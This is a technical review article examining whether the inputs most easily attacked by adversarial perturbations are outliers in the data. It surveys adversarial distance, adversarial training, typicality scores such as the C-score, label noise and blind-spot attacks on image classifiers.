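# Adversarial vulnerability and outliers: where easily attacked inputs lie in the data, and what follows for confidence and generalisation

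## Two claims about atypical inputs and the terms they use

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "airplane". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from thousands or millions of labelled pictures and then make few mistakes on new pictures of the same sort. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made networks give wrong answers by changing pictures so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. They managed this for every sample on every network they studied, and called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

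Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial vulnerability. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes the geometric reasons as still mysterious after more than a decade of work. One popular explanation is that a network learns well where it has many examples and badly where it has few, so its weak spots should be in sparse regions of the data.

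That explanation combines two claims. The off-distribution claim is that adversarial examples fall outside the data distribution, which is the probability distribution that ordinary pictures come from. The outlier claim is that the unaltered pictures that are easiest to attack are already unusual within the data. Both could be true, but they need separate evidence.

### One picture and one perturbation

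Probably the best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, where confidence is the probability that a classifier gives to the class it predicts. The researchers then shifted every colour value by .007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

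A network receives a photograph as a long list of numbers x, which is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The classifier gives x a label f(x). The labels divide the space into regions, which meet at the decision boundary. An attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a list of numbers to add to x, such that x + δ lies on the other side of the boundary.

Goodfellow and colleagues found δ for the panda in one step. They computed how the network's loss J (its measure of error) would respond to a small change in each of the image's numbers, then moved every number by the same amount ε in the direction that increased the loss: δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ). Such a faint pattern can have a large effect because the small changes add up. If a classifier scores a picture by a weighted sum of its n numbers, with weights of average magnitude m, the perturbation shifts the score by ε·m·n, although no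 number moves by more than ε. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 150,528 numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

The size of δ depends on the choice of norm, the rule for measuring a list of numbers. The max norm (L∞) is the largest change to any one number, and the Euclidean norm (L2) is ordinary straight-line length. A norm-bounded attack may use any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. On the CIFAR-10 dataset, the usual bound is a max norm of 8/255, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, so distances under different norms should never be listed in the same table column.

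Most of the evidence on both claims comes from five datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 784 pixels each, and Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing in the same format. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. The standard version of ImageNet contains full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. Most of the founding experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and used networks that are small by 2026 standards.

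### Adversarial distance, robust accuracy and adversarial training

Some pictures take more altering than others. For a clean input x, one that nobody has altered, the adversarial distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer:

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

The adversarial distance of an input x is its distance to the decision boundary. An input with a small adversarial distance is unrobust. The panda's distance in the max norm is at most .007, because a perturbation of that size changed its classification, and a more careful search might have found a smaller one.

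Usually, we can only find an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. Szegedy and colleagues noted that the exact minimum is hard to compute for a neural network. They approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for a chosen wrong label, and by searching for a weight at which the attack just succeeded. Later attacks refine this method but still follow gradients and can miss the minimum, so *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) treats the distance that such an attack returns as an upper bound on the true one.

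*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) found that the attacks of its day sometimes drastically overestimated the minimal perturbation. The exact minimum can be computed for very small problems. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) started from the output of a standard attack and used Reluplex, a program that proves properties of neural networks, to search for the provably closest adversarial example. It tested only ten MNIST digits, and some of the runs still timed out. A ranking of inputs by measured adversarial distance therefore partly reflects how well the attack worked on each input.

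Definitions also vary in whether f(x + δ) must differ from f(x) or from the true label. If it must differ from the true label, any clean input that the classifier gets wrong has a distance of zero, so outliers such as mislabelled and ambiguous pictures would go to the bottom of the ranking, whatever their distance from the boundary.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation up to a given size. Since attacks can miss perturbations that would work, a measured robust accuracy is again an upper bound. Salvatore and colleagues tested a standard CIFAR-10 network that had 94.78% accuracy on clean pictures and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. The attack succeeded on every test picture that the network had classified correctly, including ordinary ones. For networks like this one, outliers therefore cannot be the only vulnerable inputs, and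 the outlier claim has to be that the inputs needing the smallest perturbations tend to be outliers.

The standard remedy is adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples generated afresh as it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

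θ is the network's weights, y the true label, S the set of allowed perturbations and L the loss. The inner step attacks each training picture by taking repeated small gradient steps, moving the result back inside S if it leaves. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked pictures. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attack they tried, which was a large advance in 2017. They also warned that nobody can be certain a given attack has found the worst case.

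### The altered point and the starting point

The off-distribution claim dates from the start of the subject, when Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around a picture would rarely hit. They compared them to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the line even though a number drawn at random is almost never rational. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objected that this does not explain why a trained network would learn such strange boundaries. Goodfellow and colleagues objected because, as they pushed a picture further along the attack direction, the wrong answers filled broad continuous stretches rather than fine pockets. They kept the wider idea, though, writing that classifiers fail at points without high probability under the data distribution.

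The comparison with rational numbers is also ambiguous. Under a bell curve centred on zero, the rationals have a total probability of zero, yet zero itself is rational and lies where the curve is highest. A set of points can have almost no chance of being sampled and still lie where the data are densest. Showing that adversarial examples are rare therefore does not show that they are off-distribution.

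Surveys give conflicting reports on where adversarial examples lie in the data. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) notes that Gilmer and colleagues, based on their experiments, denied that adversarial examples come from a different distribution than legitimate data. In *It Is All About Data* (2023), Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues conclude from their review of 77 papers that adversarial examples are commonly found in low-density regions.

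The outlier claim has a shorter history. In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) deliberately left "outlier" undefined and proposed five scores for how well each example is represented in its dataset. One was adversarial distance, because they reasoned that well-represented examples should be harder to attack. They credited the idea to Stock and Cissé (2017), who had counted the gradient steps an attack needed, but they instead measured the length of the smallest perturbation found. At this stage the claim was an assumption behind the score, supported by the finding that adversarial distance ranked inputs much as the other scores did. A conspicuous exception was the digit "1" in MNIST, which networks classify with very high confidence but which is easy to perturb into another class.

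*Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that a network's confidence is less trustworthy on unrobust inputs. Qin, Wang and colleagues explained that these inputs lie close to the decision boundary, where a network ought to be unsure and often is not. That argument does not depend on whether the inputs are outliers. They also designed a training method around the finding, and it helped on corrupted pictures too. They explained this benefit by saying that unrobust inputs can count as outliers of the data distribution, citing Carlini and colleagues. They used this claim as an established result, though it had been a working assumption in 2019.

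This reasoning could be circular. If an input counts as an outlier because its adversarial distance is small, the outlier claim is true by definition and explains nothing. Testing the claim requires a score of atypicality that doesn't involve an attack.

The two claims are also logically independent, because one is about the perturbed input x + δ and the other is about the clean input x. Suppose the data are spread evenly around a horizontal circle in three-dimensional space, with the left half in one class and the right half in the other. The classifier responds weakly to left-right position but very strongly to height, which never varies in the data. Raising or lowering a point slightly then changes its predicted label. The adversarial examples all lie off the circle, as the off-distribution claim predicts, but no clean point is an outlier, because the data are equally dense all around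 the circle.

Suppose that the data lie on a line, in two bell curves with standard deviation 1 centred at −3 and +3, and that the decision boundary is at 0. The easily attacked inputs are those near 0, where the data are about 2% as dense as at the peaks, so the outlier claim holds. But the data are equally dense at −0.05 and +0.05, so if an attack moves a point from one to the other, the adversarial example belongs to the distribution if the original point did.

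The same line shows that the converse of the outlier claim does not hold. An input at +6 is rarer than one at 0, but it is twice as far from the boundary as an input at the centre of its class. Unrobust inputs may well be outliers even if most outliers are robust.

Both claims can fail in the same case. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) recounts a proof that when data lie on concentric high-dimensional spheres, even an optimal classifier has adversarial examples. If the points cover each sphere evenly, none is more typical than any other, so unusual starting points cannot explain the adversarial examples. These examples need not lie off the spheres either.

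### Low density, off the manifold, outside the typical set

"Outside the distribution" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a point can be outside in one sense while inside in another.

Density at a point is the probability a distribution assigns to a small region around it, divided by that region's volume. A photograph of a panda on a skateboard is presumably in a low-density region, because such pictures occur but are rare.

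Distance from the data manifold is a different quantity. Researchers who use it assume that natural pictures lie on a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the pictures in one CIFAR-10 class vary along only about 20 dimensions out of 3,072, though their method tends to underestimate. The skateboarding panda is a real photograph, so it lies on the surface, in a sparse part of it. An ordinary panda with a little static added lies slightly off the surface, right beside a crowded part. Density and a manifold are awkward to discuss together because a perfectly thin surface has no volume, so density in the full space would be infinite on the surface and zero everywhere else. In practice, researchers use a smoothed model of the data and report that model's densities.

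The typical set is the region where almost all samples fall. In one or two dimensions it surrounds the point of highest density, so the distinction between them hardly matters. In thousands of dimensions it can lie far from that point. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, each coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A sample's squared distance from the centre, where the density is highest, is a sum of 3,072 terms that average 1 each. The distance is therefore near √3072, about 55.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and almost every sample lies in a thin shell between 52 and 59 units from the centre.

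The density, however, is highest at the centre. The log density at x is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, so it is 3072/2 = 1,536 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher at the centre than at a typical sample. This makes the density itself higher by a factor of roughly 10 to the power 667. Samples never occur there because the region around the centre has so little volume that it contains almost no probability despite its high density.

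A point can have very high density and still lie outside the typical set. Shrinking a typical sample towards the centre by a tenth raises its log density by about 292 nats, to a higher value than that of any sample the distribution will realistically produce. But the shrunken sample is only 49.9 from the centre, nearly eight standard deviations inside the shell where typical samples lie.

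## Scoring how atypical an ordinary input is

Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so researchers mostly score how unusual a clean input is by looking at how trained classifiers behave on it. If many separately trained networks give a picture the same label with high confidence, the training data probably contain many similar pictures, and if the networks disagree, the data probably contain few.

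Besides adversarial distance, Carlini and colleagues proposed four scores of this kind that involve no attack.

### Attack difficulty as a sign of typicality

In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cissé (2017) counted attack steps to choose a few examples that would show people what a network had learned about a class. They attacked ImageNet photographs with up to ten gradient steps. Photographs that the network still classified correctly after ten steps became "prototypes" of their class, while those whose predicted label changed after one step became "criticisms", which fit the class badly.

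To test the selection, they showed participants six pictures from each of six classes and asked which class a further picture belonged to. When the six pictures were three prototypes and three criticisms chosen by attack, participants were right 57.06% of the time, against 49.80% for randomly chosen pictures and 50.64% for MMD-critic, an earlier statistical method of choosing examples. Guessing would give about 17%. With 1,600 answers spread over seven conditions, each figure has a sampling error of about three percentage points, so the advantage over MMD-critic is only about 1.4 standard errors and could be due to chance.

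Stock and Cissé's second result, on basketball pictures, bears more directly on the outlier claim. About 55% of the basketball pictures in the training set included a white person, and about 53% included a Black person. In the small set of prototypes and criticisms they inspected, about 78% of the prototypes included a Black person, while 90% of the criticisms included a white person. Basketball pictures with white people were common in the training set, yet they made up most of the easily attacked group. How hard a picture was to attack seems to have tracked how typical it was for the network, which can differ from how common such pictures are in the dataset.

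### The five scores

The first score is the adversarial distance d(x), which Carlini and colleagues measured in the Euclidean norm. Measuring it this way took 10 to 100 times longer than counting gradient steps but was more accurate. They sometimes used the max norm instead because it was faster.

Their second score, retraining change, measures how much a network's answer on x depends on having x in the training set. They trained a network on a dataset containing x, giving weights θ, and then continued training on a separate held-out dataset, giving weights θ′. The score is the difference between the two lists of class probabilities, p = f_θ(x) and q = f_θ′(x):

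D(p, q) = Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ) · log(pₖ / qₖ).

This quantity, the symmetric KL divergence, is zero when the lists match and grows as they differ more. A well-represented input should have enough similar pictures in the held-out data for the answer to stay the same. The second stage has to start from the first network's weights, because the random differences between two networks trained from scratch made the rankings unstable. To score test inputs, the researchers swapped the two datasets, training on the test data and then retraining on the original training data.

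Ensemble disagreement compares many networks with each other. For N networks f₁ to f_N, the score is the average difference over all pairs:

(1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ JS(fᵢ(x), fⱼ(x)).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ. The networks varied in size, on the reasoning that even a weak model should be able to learn a well-represented input. For ImageNet, the ensemble was eleven pretrained networks of different designs.

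The fourth score, mean confidence, uses the same sort of ensemble:

(1/N) Σᵢ maxₖ fᵢ(x)ₖ.

One ensemble score averages the highest class probability from each network. Neither ensemble score depends on whether the networks are right, so a picture they all confidently misclassify counts as well-represented.

The last score comes from privacy research. Differential privacy is a guarantee that no single training example can much affect the trained model. Formally, if Z and Z′ are datasets that differ in one entry, M is the training procedure and S is any set of possible results, then

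P[M(Z) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(Z′) ∈ S] + δ,

where δ is now a small allowance for failure rather than a perturbation. A smaller ε means stricter privacy. The standard training method, DP-SGD, shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length and then adds random noise to the update. Carlini and colleagues trained networks at a range of privacy levels and scored each input by the smallest ε at which the networks classified it reliably, which they took to mean that at least 90% of the less private networks also got it right.

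Intuitively, a common pattern survives the noise because many examples push the weights in the same direction, while the push from a lone example is too small to matter. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) have since supported this in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*. They prove for two-layer networks that shortening and noise together suppress the learning of unusual but informative patterns, which makes test error higher on long-tailed inputs (those with rare features) than overall. But they define the long tail by how strongly an input's features align with the weights of a network trained without privacy, so this definition of rarity also depends on a trained model.

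Carlini and colleagues tried and rejected two other scores. The size of an input's gradient varied too much from one trained network to another, and the order in which a network learned its inputs depended on the architecture. *Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients* (2022) later replaced gradient size with the variance of an input's gradients, normalised within each class, and found consistent results across two architectures and three datasets. Pictures with low variance tended to show the object from a standard viewpoint against a plain background, while those with high variance tended to have clutter or odd angles.

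### How far the scores agree

Carlini and colleagues found that all five scores were strongly correlated overall on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ensemble disagreement and mean confidence had the strongest correlation, as expected, because both summarise the same ensemble.

The less expected result was that adversarial distance and retraining change were very strongly correlated on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The researchers attributed this to the decision boundary. An attack moves the input towards a fixed boundary, while retraining moves the boundary and leaves the input unchanged. In both cases, the classification of an input close to the boundary changes easily. The researchers suggested using retraining change as a substitute for adversarial distance on tasks such as translation, where adversarial examples are hard to define.

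On ImageNet, adversarial distance correlated best with ensemble disagreement and confidence instead. Carlini and colleagues suggested that this is because ImageNet is much harder. An MNIST network gives a probability of 0.999 or more to most digits, including mislabelled ones, so its confidence is a poor guide to which digits lie near the boundary. An ImageNet network's confidence varies much more, so it is a better guide to adversarial distance.

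They also tested whether people agreed with the rankings by recruiting 400 evaluators, who assessed over 100,000 images from the three smaller datasets. Each evaluator saw grids of nine random images from one class and picked either the best or the worst example in each grid. For all five scores, people mostly chose poorly represented images as the worst and better represented ones as the best.

In a side study, 50 evaluators saw identical grids of images. Their agreement was 80% on the worst image but only 27% on the best, where random choice would give 11%. Human judgement is therefore a good check on the outlier end of a ranking but a weak one on the typical end.

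People's choices of the worst image agree moderately with the ranking by adversarial distance. On MNIST, 25% of the images people chose as worst were in the bottom tenth by adversarial distance, compared with the 10% expected if their choices were unrelated to the ranking. If people had always picked the lowest-ranked image in the grid, the figure would be 61%, because 39% of random grids of nine contain no image from the bottom tenth.

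The wording of the task also meant that it tested for wrong labels and ambiguity more than for rarity. For airplanes, evaluators had to pick any image that was not an airplane or, if all of them were, the one that was hardest to recognise. They would have had little reason to pick a bright, clear photograph of a very unusual airplane as the worst image, even if the dataset contained nothing else like it.

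### Where the scores come apart

The MNIST digit "1" is the clearest exception to the claim that easily attacked inputs are outliers. It is easy to attack even though the networks classify it with high confidence. It is also the most common digit in the training set, so it would not be an outlier by either confidence or frequency.

Retraining change agrees with adversarial distance here. In Carlini and colleagues' breakdown by class, no "1" is in the best-represented fifth of MNIST by retraining change. This fits their explanation that both scores measure closeness to the boundary. The shape of the digit may be part of the reason, since a "1" is mostly blank space and a few added pixels could make it resemble a "7" or a "4". If so, adversarial distance partly reflects how different two classes look, and comparing inputs within a class would be safer than comparing them across the whole dataset.

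Carlini and colleagues searched systematically for other disagreements between the scores. They combined adversarial distance and retraining change into a boundary score, and the two ensemble scores into a single ensemble score. They looked for inputs in the top quarter by the ensemble score but in the bottom half by both the boundary score and the privacy score. They called these inputs memorised exceptions, because a network could only have become so confident about them by learning them individually.

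Among Fashion-MNIST shirts, the memorised exceptions include one that looks like a dress, several that look like shorts, and many that could pass for T-shirts or pullovers. These pictures fit the outlier claim because they are odd, private training fails on them, and they lie close to the boundary. But the researchers warn that such sets are likely to contain labelling errors and ambiguous pictures. About 10% of the 5,000 training images ranked lowest by adversarial distance in Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 met the definition of a memorised exception.

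Uncommon submodes show the opposite pattern. These inputs are in the bottom quarter by the privacy score but in the top half by the boundary and ensemble scores. On MNIST they include every "1" with serifs in the training set. The serif "1"s form a small, consistent group, too rare for a privately trained network to learn but easy for an ordinary one. By the boundary score they are more robust than the typical "1", which makes them a real example of how outliers need not be easy to attack.

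The size of these sets proves little, since three unrelated scores would also place about 6% of inputs in each. The evidence is in their contents, because a random selection would not have included all the serif "1"s.

### How much of the agreement is distance to the boundary?

Evidence for the outlier claim has to come from human judgements and the four scores that involve no attack, because using attack-based scores would be circular. However, several of those four scores also depend on the decision boundary.

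In a linear classifier with two classes, some of the agreement is automatic. Let m = w·x + b be the classifier's raw score for x, which it converts into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The boundary is at m = 0, and the adversarial distance, which is the Euclidean distance from x to the boundary, is |m|/‖w‖. The confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−|m|)). Both increase with |m|, so they rank all inputs in the same order, whatever the distribution of the data.

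Retraining change follows a similar pattern. If retraining raises m by 0.5 for every input, then p for an input on the boundary goes from 0.5 to about 0.62, and the symmetric KL divergence is about 0.061. For an input that starts at p = 0.99, p rises only to 0.994 and the divergence is about 0.002, roughly 30 times smaller. Ensemble disagreement behaves the same way if the networks' raw scores differ by similar amounts on every input. An input near the boundary would therefore look atypical by all four scores even if the data were densest there.

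Neural networks are not linear, and the MNIST "1"s show that their confidence does not always track adversarial distance. Even so, adversarial distance and retraining change are probably strongly correlated mostly because they measure the same thing, as Carlini and colleagues presume. Much of the link with confidence on ImageNet may have the same origin. The privacy score is better evidence because it depends on how many training examples support a pattern, though the noise in private training also shifts the final boundary and would tend to flip nearby inputs first. Human judgements are the most independent check, but people were also partly judging which pictures could belong to another class.

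Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, developed a score that involves neither an attack nor a network that has seen the input. Their consistency score, or C-score, is the probability that a network will classify x correctly after training on data that exclude it:

C(x, y) = Eₙ[ P( f(x; D without (x, y)) = y ) ],

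where y is the label of x, D is a random training set of n examples, and Eₙ averages over different values of n. A typical picture is easy to classify after seeing a few others, so its C-score is high. A picture with no close relatives stays difficult however much data the network sees. To estimate the score on CIFAR-10, they trained 2,000 networks at each training-set size, from 10% to 90% of the available data.

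The C-score still depends on classifiers, but rankings from four convolutional architectures had correlations above 0.91 on CIFAR-10. The C-score also agreed closely with learning speed, measured as the average probability that a network gave to the correct label over the course of training. The rank correlation between the two peaked at about 0.9. Jiang and colleagues found that such running averages are more stable than measurements from a single moment in training, which may be why they had more success with learning speed than Carlini's team did with learning order.

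They also compared the C-score with direct estimates of density. They centred a small bell-shaped bump on every training picture and added up the heights of the bumps at x, so x scored highly if many pictures lay nearby in pixel space. They did this with all neighbours, with neighbours of the same class only, and with other classes counting against x. They also tried the local outlier factor, an established method that compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. They measured agreement with the C-score by rank correlation, where 1 means the same ordering.

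| Density estimate on raw pixels | Rank correlation, CIFAR-10 | Rank correlation, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| All neighbours, ignoring labels | −0.064 | −0.098 |
| Same-class neighbours only | −0.009 | 0.117 |
| Same-class neighbours minus other classes | 0.083 | 0.105 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.103 | 0.151 |

None of these is a useful substitute. Jiang and colleagues attribute the failure to raw pixels, because two pictures of the same object can have very different pixel values. An outlier according to classifiers is thus very different from a picture in a sparse part of pixel space, and evidence about the first supports few conclusions about the second.

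The estimates improved when the researchers measured distances in a trained network's last hidden layer, where pictures with similar content tend to lie close together. The best version still counted neighbours of the same class in a picture's favour and neighbours of other classes against it, while the version that ignored labels did worst. This matters for the circularity problem, because we would expect a picture surrounded by other classes to lie near a boundary. The C-score seems to reflect how consistent a picture's surroundings are as well as how crowded.

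In *APEX*, Ren, Luo and Li (2026) added random noise to a network's hidden layers and recorded the "escape noise", the smallest noise level σ at which the network gave its original answer in no more than half of repeated trials. For ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, escape noise correlated strongly with the C-score. It also correlated with the memorisation score, which measures how much accuracy on a training input drops when that input is left out of training. Regular pictures withstood much more noise than irregular ones. Adding noise to the pictures themselves gave similar trends.

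This is decent support for a link between atypicality and instability, because the C-score comes from networks that were not trained on the input. It is weaker support for the outlier claim, because random noise rarely points along the shortest route to the decision boundary. A picture could therefore withstand a lot of noise and still have a small adversarial distance.

### Rare inputs and wrong labels

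A picture can score as atypical because it shows something unusual or because it is mislabelled. Jiang and colleagues inspected the pictures with the lowest C-scores in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found apparent labelling errors, ambiguous pictures, and valid but unusual ones such as a burning forest and a fallen bottle. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, mislabelled pictures tended to have the lowest scores, with rare valid ones just above them.

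This matters for the outlier claim because a wrongly labelled picture can be easy to attack without being unusual. If a network memorises an ordinary picture of a dog as a cat, it may create a small "cat" region among the dogs, and the picture will be easy to attack because it is close to the edge of that region. A correlation between adversarial distance and atypicality might come largely from such cases.

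Ren and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, keeping the pictures the same but giving random labels to an increasing share of them. The average escape noise fell steadily as that share rose, so bad labels alone were enough to make the networks' answers less stable. The effect was clear only for noise in the hidden layers. Noise added to the input showed no consistent relationship with the share of random labels, so the result may not carry over to adversarial distance.

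Random labelling errors are fairly easy to find when there are many of them. Jiang and colleagues gave random labels to 25% of the CIFAR-10 training set and ranked the pictures by how quickly they were learned. Over 95% of the quarter learned most slowly had random labels. Separating errors from difficult but valid pictures is harder, because networks learn both slowly.

*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) tested whether mislabelled pictures can be identified by the entropy of a network's predictions, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. Entropy fell steadily during training for correctly labelled pictures in general and stayed high for mislabelled ones, but it did not reliably distinguish mislabelled pictures from correctly labelled ones that were hard to learn. Comparing the predictions with the given labels helped, because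 the two usually matched throughout training for easy pictures, matched some of the time for hard but valid ones, and mostly continued to differ for mislabelled ones.

Carlini's two ensemble scores lack this information because they ignore the given label. If an ensemble confidently classifies a picture labelled "cat" as a dog, both scores rate the picture as typical, but its C-score is close to zero. Using the scores together should therefore help distinguish likely label errors, where the networks confidently agree on a different label, from pictures that are probably ambiguous or unfamiliar, where the networks disagree.

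Errors may remain detectable after a network has learned to reproduce them. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) audited a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, on a version of CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors. By the end of training, the network had fitted 99% of the wrong labels. In one run, the first twelve training pictures that the audit flagged all had wrong labels, and it proposed the true class for ten of them. However, wrongly labelled pictures are easier to separate from correctly labelled pictures in general than from rare ones, because most correctly labelled pictures are ordinary. A better test of the outlier claim would be to remove the known errors and check whether the remaining unusual pictures are still easier to attack.

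## Why atypical inputs tend to lie near the decision boundary

An unusual picture isn't necessarily easy to attack, because its adversarial distance depends on where the classes lie relative to each other and, for a trained network, on how tightly the training data constrain the boundary.

### When the boundary runs through a gap

Suppose again that two equally common classes lie on a line, each a bell curve with variance 1, but that their means are now +2 and −2. The best classifier still puts its boundary at 0, so the adversarial distance of an input x is |x|. The table gives the density at four inputs and the confidence a correct classifier would have there, first for these means and then for means of +0.5 and −0.5.

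| Input x | Adversarial distance | Density, means ±2 | Correct confidence, means ±2 | Density, means ±0.5 | Correct confidence, means ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.054 | 0.50 | 0.352 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.074 | 0.88 | 0.320 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.20 | above 0.999 | 0.074 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.002 | almost 1 | 0.000008 | 0.99 |

With the means at ±2, the data are less than half as dense at 0.5 as at 2, and an input at 0.5 is a quarter as far from the boundary as one at 2. This fits the outlier claim. The input at 5 is again a robust outlier. About 14% of inputs have a lower density than an input at 0.5. About 43% of these lie within 0.5 of the boundary, and the rest lie more than 3.4 from it, beyond their class mean.

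With the means at ±0.5, the two curves merge into a single hump that peaks at the boundary, so the inputs nearest the boundary are the most typical. The density here dips between the classes only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart, which is also when the best classifier exceeds 84% accuracy. Image datasets probably do have such gaps between classes. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Yang and colleagues that found the classes already well separated in the input space.

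The claim that outliers tend to lie near the boundary applies only to outliers between well-separated classes of similar spread. Xiong and colleagues describe a proof by Richardson and Weiss that the best classifier for two Gaussian classes is robust if their variances match, but can be vulnerable if they differ strongly. For example, if one class has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the other has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the centre of the narrow class is about ten times as dense as the centre of the broad one. Yet it is only 0.28 from the boundary, while the centre of the broad class is 1.7 away. The MNIST "1", which is common but easy to attack, may be a similar case.

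### Too few samples to place the boundary

The classifier in these examples is derived from the exact distributions of both classes, whereas a network is fitted only to its training pictures. Where those are sparse, many different boundaries fit them equally well. Ordinary training mainly rewards correct answers on the training pictures, so the boundary may pass very close to an isolated picture.

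Sanyal and colleagues illustrated this with points spread evenly over separate circles of different sizes in a plane, each circle belonging to one of two classes. The small circles contained few points and represented rare subpopulations. With ordinary training, two networks of different shapes classified every circle correctly but left very small margins around many of them. The same networks, when trained adversarially, left wider margins around the circles they classified correctly but misclassified some of the small ones.

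Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, looked for the same effect in pictures. They measured how far each test picture was from its five nearest training pictures, comparing a network's hidden-layer activations instead of raw pixels. They then attacked adversarially trained networks on every test picture the networks classified correctly. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacks tended to succeed more often on pictures further from the training data. The trend was similar whether the activations came from an ordinary or an adversarially trained network.

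The distance score involves no attack, so this is good evidence for the outlier claim. However, a picture may be far from all its neighbours simply because the network has left it between two classes.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that about half of CIFAR-10's test pictures lie in "blind spots", regions where the training data are too sparse for adversarial training to protect against attacks. These pictures can hardly all be outliers, since they make up half the test set. In high dimensions, even an ordinary picture may be far from every training picture, because no practical training set can fill the space. Sparse training data could therefore explain why many ordinary inputs are vulnerable too.

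Zhang and colleagues created blind-spot pictures by changing each pixel value x of a test picture to αx + β, which lowers the contrast and can lighten the background. They then attacked these pictures on the MNIST network, which was trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, the network's accuracy was 98.5%, compared with 98.2% on the original digits, but attacks within that bound succeeded 93.65% of the time instead of 9.7%. Lower contrast also shrinks the differences between digits, so they recounted with the bound reduced to 0.27, and 82.5% of attacks still succeeded. The smaller bound made much more difference with α = 0.9 and no shift, where it lowered the success rate from 75.2% to 15.2%.

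It is unclear whether these digits are outliers. Zhang and colleagues treat them as part of the true distribution because people recognise them easily, though MNIST digits have black backgrounds. By their distance score, digits with α = 0.7 and β = 0 were hardly further from the training data than the originals, yet attacks on them succeeded 82.45% of the time under the reduced bound. Either the score does not measure the kind of rarity that matters, or something other than rarity made these digits vulnerable.

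Some work assumes that density and vulnerability are linked. Xiong and colleagues describe a method by Naseer and colleagues that identifies low-density classes by checking which ones a network misclassifies after the smallest perturbations. This may be a useful way to choose where to add data, but it isn't evidence for the link because the method assumes it.

### Mislabelled neighbours

Wrong labels can also bring the boundary closer. When a network memorises a mislabelled picture, the correctly labelled pictures around it become easier to attack.

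Sanyal and colleagues proved that this affects any classifier that fits noisy labels perfectly, whatever its design. Suppose that N balls of radius ρ together cover a share c of the data, that each has probability at least c/N, and that each contains points of only one class. Flip each training label with probability η. If the number of training samples m satisfies

m ≥ (N / (ηc)) · log(N/δ),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least a share c of all inputs have an error within distance 2ρ. With that many samples, every ball very probably contains a mislabelled training point, and no two points in a ball are more than 2ρ apart. For 100 balls covering 90% of the data, with 1% of labels wrong and δ = 0.05, about 84,500 samples are enough.

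Random labelling errors explain small adversarial distances without giving outliers any special role. These errors are most common where there are most pictures, so a typical picture is more likely than an atypical one to have a mislabelled neighbour. Sanyal and colleagues note that when the data are more concentrated, a weaker attacker can do the same damage.

They tested the mechanism on a simple dataset made by adding random noise to copies of one picture of a "0" and one of a "1". They flipped some of the 4,000 training labels and trained a four-layer network until it fitted all of them, where it could. When the noise was weak, the copies were too alike for the network to memorise the wrong labels, and both test error and adversarial error stayed low. With stronger noise, the network could memorise them. At a noise variance of 1, test error remained close to zero over a range of label-error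 rates while adversarial error rose sharply.

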